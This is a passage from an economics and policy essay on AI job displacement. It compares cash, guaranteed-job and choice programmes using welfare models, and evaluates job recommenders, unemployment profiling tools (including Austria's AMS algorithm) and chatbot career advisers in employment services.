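which is the value of the first bit of free time she would give up, divided by the value of an extra euro. The richer she is, the less an extra euro is worth to her and the higher the threshold.

Suppose survival costs 1,000 euros a month, $v$ is a logarithm and $g'(1)$ is 0.5. The threshold is then $(T - 1000)/2$. The claims handler could earn at most 4,000 euros and has no other income, so she works out of need. AI then cuts the most she could earn to 800 euros, and without support she would starve. If a public fund pays her 2,000 euros, the threshold is 500 and she works by choice. If it pays 3,000, the threshold is 1,000 and she stops working, because her time is worth more to her than the 800 euros she could earn.

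A planner who maximises the total welfare of many people gives everyone the same income and phases out work, starting with the least productive people. When machines produce enough by themselves, nobody works. Stopping work for the least productive first is the reverse of a welfare system that makes people with poor prospects work for their benefits.

So far work is only a cost, as in the tax planners. But Korinek and Juelfs then add what they call work amenities, such as structure, identity and meaning. A person now works until the last hour's pay and amenities are together worth as much to her as the free time she gives up:

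$$w\,v'(c - c_0) + \alpha\,x'(\alpha h) = g'(1 - h).$$

An hour of work brings a worker an amount $\alpha$ of amenities, and $x$ is their value to her. If she values the first hour's amenities more than the free time she gives up, she will work even when $w$ is zero.

Once incomes are right, a planner who cared about her welfare would set her hours by the same equation. The planner can therefore pay everyone an unconditional income and let them choose their own hours. People who love their work will keep working and people who hate it will leave, without anyone having to measure time structure. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, similarly argues that existing welfare programmes already solve the problems of inequality and insecurity that AI unemployment would bring.

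Korinek and Juelfs allow two exceptions. Work can affect other people, for instance by creating social ties or political stability. People can also misjudge what work does for them. The right subsidy for an hour of work is then

$$s = \frac{E + A - \hat{A}}{v'(c - c_0)},$$

where $E$ is the hour's value to others, $A$ is the value of its amenities to the worker and $\hat{A}$ is the value she expects them to have. Dividing by the value of an extra euro turns the result into money. Suppose an hour of the claims handler's company is worth 2 euros to her colleagues. Its amenities are worth 5 euros to her, but she is depressed and expects only 1. The subsidy should be 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 euros an hour.

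The result can also be negative, which calls for a tax. For example, commuters crowd the roads, people who seek status lower the status of others, and some who think work makes them happy would be happier at home. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that people could agree on the numbers, and they expect society to find better sources of social ties than jobs. They would support jobs for those who want them during the transition, which they think may take a generation.

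### When the job is withdrawn

In this model, people can always work and enjoy the structure and meaning it provides, even if their labour is worth nothing. Displacement removes that option. An insurance company won't let a displaced claims handler keep working unpaid, because she would still need a desk, a manager and somebody to correct her mistakes. Since she can no longer choose to work, her free time is not evidence that she prefers it to working.

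Korinek and Juelfs prove that anyone who works by choice would need some compensation to stop, because she could have stopped already and hasn't. The sum may be more or less than her pay. They suggest it would usually be less, citing a Gallup finding that nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide are not engaged in their work. But the finding only weakly supports this, because an unengaged employee may still value her colleagues' company and the routine.

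Jacobs separates what a displaced worker loses into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha(M - T) + (N_W - N_{NW}).$$

As in Jacobs's formula for the income people want, $\alpha$ is the value of an extra euro and $T$ is the transfer she receives. The first part is lost pay and the second is everything else. Full compensation removes only the first. For the three quarters of workers who say they would leave for their full salary, the second part should be zero or negative, and income may well be enough. For the others, a planner that looks only at income would record no loss even though one remains.

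A defender of income could argue that the claims handler can use her transfer to bid for work, which might save some jobs. If AI handles claims for 1,000 euros a month, she could offer to do it for the same amount and live on that and the fund's money. This fails where collective agreements set minimum pay, where AI is faster and more accurate, or where the benefit depends on other people being there, since one person's bid can't bring back a busy office. Korinek and Juelfs themselves note that companies may automate jobs with large social benefits because those benefits don't appear in their accounts. In slides from 2026, Korinek lists the distribution of meaning and agency as a concern alongside the distribution of income.

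The argument for tracking income alone is sound for people who can still choose to work, but a planner managing displacement deals mostly with people who no longer have that choice.

### Adding the latent benefits

The textbook formula values consumption and subtracts a burden for hours worked, $u = v(c) - d(h)$. To include the latent benefits, a designer can add a term that depends on how much of them a person has, whatever their source:

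$$u = v(c) - d(h) + b(q_{\text{job}} + q_{\text{other}}).$$

Each $q$ stands for five amounts, one for each benefit on Jahoda's list. The amounts from a job and from other activities are added, and $b$ gives the value of the totals. If extra company or structure is worth less the more of it a person already has, someone with a full life outside work loses less when she loses her job. Hours in $h$ include any activity that takes effort, so the effort of a demanding course also counts against its benefits.

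The next table applies the formula to the claims handler. Her burden of work, 16 points for 40 hours, comes from the section on current planners. The figures for the benefits are invented.

| Part of the week | Latent benefits | Burden | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 hours | 20 | 1 | +19 |
| Next 10 hours | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Last 20 hours | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Whole week | 30 | 16 | +14 |

If she could keep her pay, she would be best off working about half the week. Older volunteers get most of the benefit from an hour or two a week, which gives some support to the steep start of the curve. Chan and colleagues also report that public-sector workers in Arab countries, who have lighter workloads, are more satisfied with their lives than private-sector workers. But the public-sector workers are also better paid and more secure, so their lighter workloads may not be the reason.

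With the same 3,000 euros a month, worth 107.5 points, her total now depends on what she does:

| Situation | Employed? | Hours | Latent benefits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer work that people rely on | No | 10 | 20 | 126.5 |
| Her old job | Yes | 40 | 30 | 121.5 |
| Nothing regular | No | 0 | 0 | 107.5 |
| A make-work post with no real tasks | Yes | 40 | 5 | 96.5 |

A planner that maximised employment or hours worked would move her from volunteering to the make-work post, and she would lose 30 points. One that maximised free time would leave her with nothing to do. Only a planner that tracks the benefits themselves ranks the four situations correctly.

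Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, argues instead that full employment should be the central goal of AI policy, and criticizes universal basic income for accepting permanent joblessness rather than counteracting it. Employment is easier to measure than purpose, and politicians can be held accountable for it. It is a useful indicator to monitor, but making it the objective would reward creating make-work jobs.

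The panel studies measure $\gamma$, the harm of unemployment at a given income, which already has the relief of not having to work subtracted from the lost benefits. In the example, where $b$ is 30 points, $\gamma$ would be 14. Using $\gamma$ for $b$ and then subtracting $d(h)$ would count the relief twice and imply that the claims handler gained 2 points by losing her job.

### When other people are out of work too

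One of the latent benefits, status, depends on what other people do. Joblessness seems to carry less shame where it is common, so each new displacement may slightly reduce the status cost for people who are already out of work. A simple way to write this is

$$\text{status cost to each jobless person} = \kappa(1 - J),$$

where $J$ is the share of people without a job and $\kappa$ is the cost to someone who is the only one. Averaged over the whole town, the cost is $\kappa J(1 - J)$.

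If $\kappa$ is one point of life satisfaction and 10 per cent of the town have no job, each of them loses 0.9 points and the town's average falls by 0.09. At 50 per cent, each loses 0.5 and the average falls by 0.25. At 90 per cent, each loses only 0.1 and the average again falls by 0.09. Past the halfway point, every further displacement reduces the total status loss. A planner with this formula in its objective could therefore find that the easiest way to reduce the status loss from joblessness is to put nearly everyone out of work.

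The straight-line formula is invented, and attitudes to work may change slowly. Chan and colleagues cite an American poll in which 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. It would be safer to hold the status cost at its current level when comparing plans, and to lower it only after surveys of displaced people show that it has fallen.

### Weights, floors and priority orders

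A **weighted sum** of income and latent benefits lets a planner trade away any amount of one for enough of the other, including one person's loss for other people's gain. Suppose the weights value regular company at 300 euros a month per person. A plan that isolates 100 people then counts as a loss of 30,000 euros a month. If it also raises 10,000 other people's incomes by 4 euros a month each, the gain is 40,000 euros and the planner approves it. Raising the weight on company increases the income gain needed for approval but never rules out isolating people.

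**Floors** rule out any plan that leaves someone below a set minimum, such as company on at least two days a week, however much money the plan brings. Above the floor, the planner can trade as freely as before. But a floor can be very expensive to guarantee for the last few people, and sometimes the budget can't cover every floor at once. The designer then needs a second rule for which shortfall to accept, or the planner will have no permissible plan.

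**A fixed order of priority** that puts income first and latent benefits second makes the planner consider latent benefits only when choosing between plans with equal incomes. The planner would isolate all 10,000 people to raise total income by one euro. Some individuals may rank their own priorities this strictly. Korinek and Juelfs describe a person who values the meaning of her job so much that no sum could make up for losing it, and conclude that she should keep working however rich society becomes. For a whole population, a strict order makes sense mainly when each step has a limit. For example, the planner could first bring everyone up to an adequate income, then up to an adequate level of latent benefits, and only then maximise anything.

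People can also keep the criteria separate. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies separately on agency, welfare, durability and feasibility. This suits readers who will weigh the criteria themselves, but software that has to choose a policy needs one of the rules above.

### A town with 1,000 displaced workers

The choice of rule can determine which policy ranks highest. Suppose AI displaces 1,000 workers in one town, and the government has 1.7 million euros a month to spend on them. A cash programme would give each worker 1,700 euros a month. A jobs programme would guarantee each worker a job paying 1,500 euros a month and spend the other 200 on supervision and tools. A choice programme would let each worker pick the cash or the job.

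The workers fall into three groups. Some would choose a job and gain from it. Some would choose cash but would be better off in a job, because they underestimate how much it would benefit them. The rest would choose cash and would be better off with it.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per person | 1,700 euros a month | Invented |
| Pay in a guaranteed job | 1,500 euros a month | Gramatneusiedl, 2020 |
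| Other costs of each job | 200 euros a month | Invented |
| Workers who choose a job | 250 | Survey answers, rounded |
| Workers who choose cash but underrate a job | 150 | Invented |
| Workers who choose cash and are right | 600 | Remainder |
| Life satisfaction on cash | 6.0 for everyone | Invented |
| Effect of a job apart from pay, by group | +1.0, +0.5 and −0.4 points | Invented |
| Effect of income on life satisfaction | 0.5 times the logarithm of income | Invented |

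The number who choose a job comes from Jacobs's survey, in which between a fifth and a quarter of workers refused offers about as large as the cash here, which is worth 113 per cent of the job's pay. This is a weak basis, because Jacobs asked people about the jobs they already had. In Gramatneusiedl, everyone who was offered a guaranteed job took it, but the alternative there was a lower benefit.

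A person who takes the job gives up 200 euros, which lowers their life satisfaction by 0.5 × ln(1,700/1,500) ≈ 0.06 points. The floor in this example allows at most 10 per cent of the workers to lack two or more latent benefits. The example assumes that the 600 who are right to choose cash have other sources of these benefits and that the other 400 do not.

| | Cash | Guaranteed jobs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
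| Average income | 1,700 euros | 1,500 euros | 1,650 euros |
| Average life satisfaction | 6.00 | 6.02 | 6.23 |
| Workers who lack two or more latent benefits | 400 | 0 | 150 |
| Meets the floor | No | Yes | No |

Ranking the options by income puts cash first, then choice, then guaranteed jobs. Ranking them by life satisfaction puts choice first, with guaranteed jobs narrowly ahead of cash. If having a job lowered life satisfaction for the 600 people by 0.45 points instead of 0.4, cash would overtake guaranteed jobs. The floor rules out every option except guaranteed jobs.

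The floor favours the jobs programme, which is awkward because that programme puts 600 people in jobs that make them worse off for the sake of 150 others. But jobs are not the only source of the latent benefits that the floor covers. If the choice programme also helped 50 of the 150 into a course or regular volunteering, 100 people would remain below the minimum and the programme would pass. A planner that looked only at employment could not find this solution. Adding a second floor of 1,600 euros for income would rule out both the jobs programme and the improved choice programme, because people who take jobs earn 1,500 euros. The government would then have to raise the budget or lower a floor.

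To find where the ranking flips, let $\lambda$ be the number of euros a month that the planner considers equal to one point of life satisfaction from something other than income. The scores are

$$\text{cash} = 1{,}700, \qquad \text{choice} = 1{,}650 + 0.25\lambda, \qquad \text{jobs} = 1{,}500 + 0.085\lambda.$$

Choice overtakes cash when $0.25\lambda$ exceeds 50, which happens when $\lambda$ is above 200 euros a month. That is 2,400 euros a year, less than a fifth of the £13,000 the UK Treasury assigns to a point. Jobs overtake cash only when $\lambda$ is above about 2,350 euros a month, and they never overtake choice.

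The ranking flips at 200 euros because the two programmes differ only for the 250 people who take jobs, and each of them gives up 200 euros for one point. The threshold therefore depends on how much they gain, not on how many of them there are. If they gained only 0.2 points, the ranking would flip at 1,000 euros a month, which is close to the Treasury's value, and the decision would be in doubt. A government that could afford only one study before deciding should therefore measure how much a guaranteed job helps the people who want one.

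The example also tests the second exception in Korinek and Juelfs's argument. Giving everyone a job produces higher life satisfaction than letting people choose between a job and cash only if enough of those who choose cash are making a mistake. With these numbers, about 386 of the 750 who choose cash, or just over half, would have to be mistaken. Arguing for compulsory jobs over choice therefore requires evidence that misjudgement is that common.

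### Changing the economy's aim

All three programmes start after people have lost their jobs. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving AI systems better objectives won't help much in an economy run for growth. The researchers belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop treating a rising GDP as a goal. They think that companies competing for profit will build AI that serves growth, whatever a government's planning software maximises.

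They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum levels at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. Exceeding one minimum can't make up for missing another. Their minimums cover human needs, and they add upper limits on natural resource use. This is stricter than the floors above, because a planner with floors still maximises something once it has met them.

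*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) supports part of their case with a model of competing firms. A firm that automates saves labour costs, but its former workers spend less, and most of that lost spending would have gone to other firms. The share of tasks each firm automates is

$$r = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k},$$

where $s$ is the saving, $\ell$ is the total spending lost, $N$ is the number of firms and $k$ is how quickly automation gets harder. If $s$ is 10, $\ell$ is 8, $N$ is 4 and $k$ is 20, each firm automates 40 per cent of its tasks. If the firms took account of the whole loss, they would automate 10 per cent. A basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount, whether or not they have a job, so it appears nowhere in the formula and both figures stay the same. It helps displaced workers without slowing displacement. The latent benefits that workers lose are a further cost that firms have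 no reason to count.

However, the model's remedy would change how much a firm gains from automating one more task, and a tax could do that in an economy that still pursues growth. O'Neill and colleagues also claim that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue growth as a goal. They report no experiment that tests this, and the simulated planners discussed earlier maximise whatever formula their designers write. A much more defensible claim is that profit shapes which systems companies build and how they use them.

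Growth also pays for compensating displaced workers. Korinek and Juelfs expect that supporting them would be easy in principle because machines would produce so much more, but a cap on resource use could leave less to share. O'Neill and colleagues argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met. In Stevenson's comparison of countries, life satisfaction keeps rising with the logarithm of income, which suggests that each extra euro adds less than the last but still adds something.

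O'Neill and colleagues prefer a job guarantee to a basic income as a response to displacement, because they fear a basic income would create a "meaning vacuum". AI would do the dangerous and monotonous work, and its profits would pay people to provide mental health support, education, environmental restoration and similar services. But they also want people to base their identity less on paid work, and their list of policies includes a basic income, so they are closer to supporters of a basic income than their preference suggests.

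Critics of job guarantees worry that people will stop looking for ordinary work, or that guaranteed jobs will replace ordinary ones. Kasy and Lehner tested both concerns in Gramatneusiedl. People there left short-term unemployment faster than in the comparison towns, whereas they would have left it more slowly if they had been waiting to qualify for a guaranteed job. Short-term unemployment also did not clearly rise, though it would have risen by almost half if every guaranteed job had destroyed an ordinary one. But the guaranteed jobs paid less than half the town's average wage of 3,308 euros, so few people had reason to leave or turn down other work for one.

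A more generous guarantee could have different effects. In the United States, Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee that would pay at least 25 dollars an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). In the Gulf states, where public jobs were secure and well paid, many young people stayed unemployed waiting for one instead of taking a private job. However, Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave young American men conservation work during the Great Depression. The study found that participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives, although their wages did not change in the short run. Judging a job guarantee by its first few years could miss such effects.

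The hardest question for the proposal is whether the guaranteed jobs would survive AI. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the ones most exposed to automation in 2013 tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. With estimates from 2023, that pattern weakened or reversed, and the exposed occupations included teachers and therapists, which are close to the jobs a guarantee would create. Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people do only because customers want a human to do it. Such jobs last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human and can afford to pay for one. A public guarantee removes the last condition, since the state pays, but not the other two. If a pupil would learn more from a machine, a teacher whose post exists for the teacher's own benefit may lose the sense of being needed, which is one of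 the benefits the job was meant to provide.

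## Choosing goals for systems that advise jobseekers and allocate help

A government that lets displaced workers choose between cash and a job still has to help many of them find work. Employment services do this with recommenders, which select the vacancies a jobseeker sees, and profiling tools, which predict who will be out of work for a long time so that caseworkers can help those people first. Unlike tax planners, which score a whole population, these systems deal with one person at a time and could take account of what each person wants. Most instead predict something the service or website already records. LinkedIn's recommender predicts which vacancies people will apply for or save, a Swedish one predicts clicks, and a Danish one learns from past hires.

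### What a vacancy is worth to a jobseeker

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked with the French public employment service to find a better goal. In their model, a jobseeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a vacancy is worth an application only if the job is good enough for its chance of success. The lowest acceptable value is

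$$U^* = v - R + \frac{k + R}{p}.$$

Here $v$ is the value of continuing to search, $k$ is the welfare lost by applying, $R$ is the welfare lost by being rejected and $p$ is the chance that an application leads to a hire. If $k + R$ is 0.05, the last term is 0.5 for a job with a 10 per cent chance of a hire and 2.5 for one with a 2 per cent chance, so the second job has to be much better to be worth applying for.

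The gain over continued search, $\Delta$, is the job's value minus $U^*$. The value of showing someone the vacancy is then

$$\Gamma = p\,\sigma \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta/\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much tastes differ between people who look the same in the data. If $\Delta$ is well above zero, nearly everyone applies and $\Gamma$ is close to $p\Delta$. If it is below zero, a few people still apply because they like something about the job that the data don't show, so the vacancy keeps some value.

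Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and the claims handler could see one of two vacancies. One is claims work at another insurer, which she would like but probably won't get. The other is a call-centre job, which is easier to get but less attractive.

| | Claims work | Call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hire if she applies, $p$ | 3% | 10% |
| Gain over continued search, $\Delta$ | +1 | −1 |
| Chance that she applies | 73% | 27% |
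| Chance that she applies and gets the job | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Value of showing her the vacancy, $\Gamma$ | 0.039 | 0.031 |

A recommender that ranked vacancies by her chance of being hired would show her the call-centre job, and so would one that ranked them by the chance that she applies and gets the job. The insurer's claims job is the better recommendation because she would gain much more from it. But if her chance of being hired there were 2 per cent and $\Delta$ were still 1, its $\Gamma$ would fall to 0.026 and the call-centre job would be better. A recommender that ranked vacancies by how likely she was to apply would then choose wrongly, since she would still be far more likely to apply to the insurer.

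An application shows that the jobseeker thought the job was worth the effort of applying, but not how much better it was than continuing to search. A click is even weaker evidence, because clicking takes almost no effort and people may click on jobs they would never apply for.

### Two experiments in France

Bied and colleagues started with two recommenders. The first scored how well a vacancy fitted the jobseeker's profile and stated wishes, using the employment service's weights. Occupation and skills each counted for about a third of the score, distance for a tenth and pay for less than 7 per cent. The second was a neural network trained on past hires to rank the vacancy a person had filled above other vacancies.

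The two recommenders ranked vacancies very differently. For jobseekers in transport and logistics, the vacancy with the highest predicted chance of hiring typically ranked 381st of nearly 19,000 by stated preferences, and the vacancy that best fitted a person's preferences typically ranked 3,093rd by predicted chance of hiring.

In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten vacancies. The researchers randomly assigned each jobseeker a list based on the preference score, the hiring score or one of three mixtures of the two. People clicked on 4.2 per cent of the vacancies selected using the preference score and applied to 0.45 per cent. An even mixture raised clicks by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, and received the highest average rating from jobseekers. Applications rose by about 16 per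 cent under both the hiring score and the even mixture, but these increases could have been due to chance.

The preference score produced the lowest ratings, although it followed people's stated wishes. Its weights may be part of the reason. The service's formula gives occupation more than three times as much weight as distance, but the two mattered about equally when the researchers estimated weights from the vacancies that transport workers applied to after clicking.

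In June 2023, a second experiment invited 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 took part. It compared six algorithms, including one trained to predict applications and another, Vadore.2, that combined predictions of hires and applications with stated preferences. Compared with the preference score, these two algorithms roughly doubled the application rate and raised the share of vacancies that people clicked on by about 1.2 percentage points. The older hiring score also raised clicks but did not clearly raise applications, so a service that tested it on clicks alone would have overrated it.

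The researchers then used the experiment to estimate $\Gamma$ for each vacancy, and calculated which ten vacancies each person should have seen to maximize $\Gamma$.

| Ranking based on | Chance of a hire per application | Average $\Gamma$, × 10,000 | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | 0.43% | 0.32 | 24% |
| Past hires, simpler model | 1.14% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Past hires, neural network | 1.38% | 0.85 | 63% |
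| Even mixture of Vadore.2 and preferences | 1.54% | 0.99 | 73% |
| Applications | 1.36% | 1.12 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 1.87% | 1.22 | 91% |
| $\Gamma$ itself | 1.94% | 1.35 | 100% |

Ranking by applications reached 83 per cent of the best possible score. Bied and colleagues call the 17 per cent shortfall modest, and it is small compared with the loss from ranking by the preference score. They warn that the shortfall could be much larger where recommendations more strongly affect whether people apply.

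The last column probably overstates how well Vadore.2 did. The researchers estimated hiring chances from the algorithms' own scores, and only the Vadore.2 score clearly predicted who got hired. Algorithms tend to do well on measures built largely from their own predictions. Actual hires would be a more independent test, but 309,730 recommendations led to only 1,752 applications, and very few of those applications led to jobs. Neither experiment had a group that received no recommendations, so they cannot show whether any of the lists helped people find work.

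### What the index leaves out

In the French results, the index also differed little from a count of hires. $\Gamma$ equals the chance that someone applies and gets the job, multiplied by the average gain from such a hire. When only about 0.6 per cent of recommendations lead to an application, the model implies that this average gain is almost the same for every vacancy. Vadore.2 scored 1.221 on $\Gamma$ and 1.214 on the expected number of hires per 10,000 recommendations. Job quality therefore affects the index almost entirely by influencing whether people apply.

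The objective thus bases a job's value on preferences and applications, not on how people fare once they start work. An advertisement may list the pay and the distance, but rarely whether colleagues eat together or whether anyone would notice a day's absence. People may also misjudge what a job would do for them. Someone who is depressed and expects little from any job will apply for few, so a system trained on applications would give most vacancies a low value for her, including some that would help her a great deal.

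A service could correct this by asking people about their lives after they start work. Suppose surveys showed that people like the claims handler gained 0.4 points of life satisfaction from claims jobs, where they often work alone and expect the next layoffs, and 0.9 points from call-centre jobs. Multiplying each gain by her chance of ending up in that job gives 0.009 for claims work and 0.024 for the call centre, which reverses the ranking by $\Gamma$.

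Experiments like the French ones could not produce enough hires for these surveys. To detect a half-point difference between two groups, a survey needs 500 hires, 250 in each group. At 1.2 hires per 10,000 recommendations, that would take about four million recommendations. But the employment service recorded 75,744 hires in the region in 48 weeks of 2019. Surveying one in twenty of those people would give almost 3,800 answers, enough to compare broad types of job.

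The model also treats each person separately. If a recommender shows the same vacancy to hundreds of people, each applicant is less likely to get the job and more of them face rejection. Mass displacement would make this worse, because thousands of people with the same skills would start looking for work at the same time. Bied and colleagues point to methods that spread recommendations across vacancies, but did not use them in these experiments.

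### Predicting who will be out of work longest

Recommenders cost little per person, but training places and time with experienced caseworkers are scarce. Profiling tools help employment offices decide who gets them. A model trained on past jobseekers' records predicts how long each new jobseeker will be out of work, based on their characteristics. The office then helps those with the longest predicted time out of work until it runs out of places.

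Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, tested such a tool on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained it on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. It predicted how many days each person would be out of work, up to two years, and explained 15 per cent of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

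Suppose 1,000 people register with an office that can help 250 of them. About 150 will be out of work for more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. With the model, the office would reach about 84 of the 150, compared with about 38 if it picked people at random. It would miss the other 66. The remaining 166 places would go to people who would find work within a year anyway. To reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, the office would need about 400 places.

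Adding places usually helped more than improving predictions. When places were limited, adding places for another 10 per cent of jobseekers reached more of the long-term unemployed than using a model that explained another 10 per cent of the variation. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of them than the complex model, and a caseworker can explain the tree to the person it affects.

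*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), a second German study, examined which data such a tool needs. Most of the gain came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency, such as earlier spells of unemployment and benefit claims. Details of their last job, education and age added comparatively little. Both German studies are simulations, because employment offices there still rely on caseworkers' judgement to assess jobseekers.

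None of the variables in the 2026 study describes how people feel or what they want. The researchers suggest testing whether interviews or questionnaires would improve the predictions. But if the predicted outcome is still time out of work, a question about loneliness will count as useful only if lonely people take longer to find jobs.

The same study uses a simulated cash programme in Ethiopia to show how much the choice of goal can matter, even when both goals favour the poor and the households and costs are the same. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, the best plan expanded the household survey and the number of payments together. When the goal gave more weight to payments to poorer households, the best plan spent much of the early budget on the survey alone.

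### Long unemployment and large gains from help

Systems that advise jobseekers and allocate help can reasonably use time out of work as the outcome. Employment services already record it, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. Long spells also do harm, because most unemployed people show little sign of getting used to being out of work. A typical jobseeker probably has a better year if they spend fewer months of it out of work.

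However, a long predicted spell does not show that a person suffers from it, or that help would shorten it. A course also affects people while it lasts, by giving them company and a timetable. The gain from a place on a course, in WELLBYs, is

$$G = \frac{L \times s}{12} + C,$$

where $L$ is the number of points of life satisfaction a person loses while out of work, $s$ is the number of months the course would save, and $C$ is the gain from being on the course.

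In this invented example, an office has two places for four people.

| Jobseeker | Predicted months out of work | $s$ | $L$ | $C$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 63, content to wait for her pension | 22 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Aged 36, would rather be at home with a small child | 18 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Aged 52, out of work for the third time | 15 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Aged 45, lives alone | 9 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

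Targeting by predicted duration gives the places to the women aged 63 and 36, for a total gain of 0.06 WELLBYs. Targeting by months saved gives them to the women aged 45 and 36, and the gain rises to 0.75. Targeting by expected wellbeing gives them to the women aged 45 and 52, and the gain rises to 1.15, although this saves six months out of work instead of seven.

A sensible caseworker would have to talk to the 63-year-old to learn that she doesn't want the place. The wellbeing rule is hard to apply because nobody knows $L$, $s$ and $C$ for an individual. One life-satisfaction rating is too noisy, and personal characteristics predicted people's answers poorly in Jacobs's survey. An office could instead estimate averages for a few groups, defined by answers to simple questions such as whether someone wants a job and whether they have regular weekly activities. It could also offer places only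 to people who want them, which in this example would probably exclude the first two women without any estimate.

Even a perfect estimate of $G$ would not settle who should get help. Someone who rates her life at 3 and would gain 0.4 might have a stronger claim than someone at 7 who would gain 0.5. A minimum guarantee, such as a place for anyone who has no regular activity and asks for one, would protect people whose lives are going badly but whose expected gain is small.

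### Austria's algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, nearly introduced a profiling tool nationwide. The tool predicted people's chances of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, education, health and the regional labour market, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. One version predicted whether someone would work for at least three months in the seven months after registering. The tool then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances.

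The Austrian plan would have given most of the support to jobseekers with medium predicted prospects. The German simulations instead gave priority to those with the worst prospects, so the same prediction can lead to nearly opposite decisions. The Austrian plan makes sense if people with good prospects don't need help and people with poor prospects wouldn't benefit from it. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving money from the low group to the middle group would therefore not have brought the expected gains in efficiency.

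The plan looks even weaker if the goal is wellbeing. Many participants in Gramatneusiedl's job guarantee would probably have been in the low group, yet the program gave them security, activity and recognition.

Critics objected mainly to how the model treated particular groups. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, reported that it gave lower scores to women and disabled people, and considered this very likely illegal. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* linked the tool to austerity politics. A lower score can be accurate if employers discriminate, but its effect on a person depends on how the office uses it. Under the Austrian plan, a woman whose score fell from high to medium would have qualified for more support, while one whose score fell from medium to low would have lost that support. Under the German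 rule, a prediction of worse prospects could only have improved a woman's chances of getting help.

The service said its advisers would make the final decision, but the data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, a few months before its planned introduction. The dispute went through several courts, including the Supreme Administrative Court, which gave its judgment in December 2023 (analysed in Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service because advisers could overrule the score.

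Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) no longer has the tool, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting its continued use. The service had to delete the data and nearly everything it had developed in 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the ruling that it would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regressions, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. A newer model might predict employment more accurately, but someone would still have to decide which group should get the help.

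### Chatbots as career advisers

A chatbot could be a better adviser than a job recommender for someone whose occupation is disappearing. A recommender can only rank the vacancies it has, while a chatbot can ask a former claims handler what she misses about her job and suggest a course, volunteering or a different occupation.

Career guidance services already routinely ask people about themselves. The Berufskompass, an online questionnaire from the Austrian employment service (AMS), covers interests, personality, strengths and expectations of a future job, and then suggests occupations. The AMS reports that about 140,750 people completed it in 2025. A chatbot could also follow up on answers. If someone says she wants to work with people, it could ask whether she means colleagues, customers or people who depend on her.

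A chatbot's goal is harder to inspect than a ranking formula. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and someone who has just lost her job may rate encouragement more highly than a warning that her plan is unlikely to work. A good rating at the end of a conversation, like a click, is weak evidence of how she will be doing six months later. A chatbot that recommended the same few safe occupations to everyone would also create the crowding that the French model leaves out.

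An employment service could test this by randomly offering jobseekers the questionnaire, a chatbot or a conversation with a human adviser, and surveying all of them after six months. Advice alone may have only a small effect, and the trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group to detect a difference of a tenth of a point in life satisfaction. A service with as many users as Austria's could recruit that many within a year.

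### What to ask, record and follow up

The French system recorded clicks, applications, hires and ratings of vacancies. The German models predicted time out of work, and the Austrian model predicted employment. To learn whether its advice improved people's lives, a service could keep these records and also ask those people a few questions.

| When | What to ask or record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
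| At registration | Whether she would have kept her old job on the same terms; whether she wants a paid job now, and for how many hours | Deciding whether to suggest jobs, courses or unpaid activities |
| At registration | Life satisfaction; whether anyone relies on her at set times; how often she sees people outside her family; how long her income is secure | A starting point for later comparisons, and a prompt for the adviser |
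| With each recommendation | What she saw, clicked on and applied for; the result; her reason for refusing | Estimating $p$ and $\Delta$ |
| Three months into a new job | The same wellbeing questions; whether she would take the job again | Correcting the value the system gives to that type of job |
| A year after registration, with or without a job | The same questions; whether she is still in any job she found | Judging the service |

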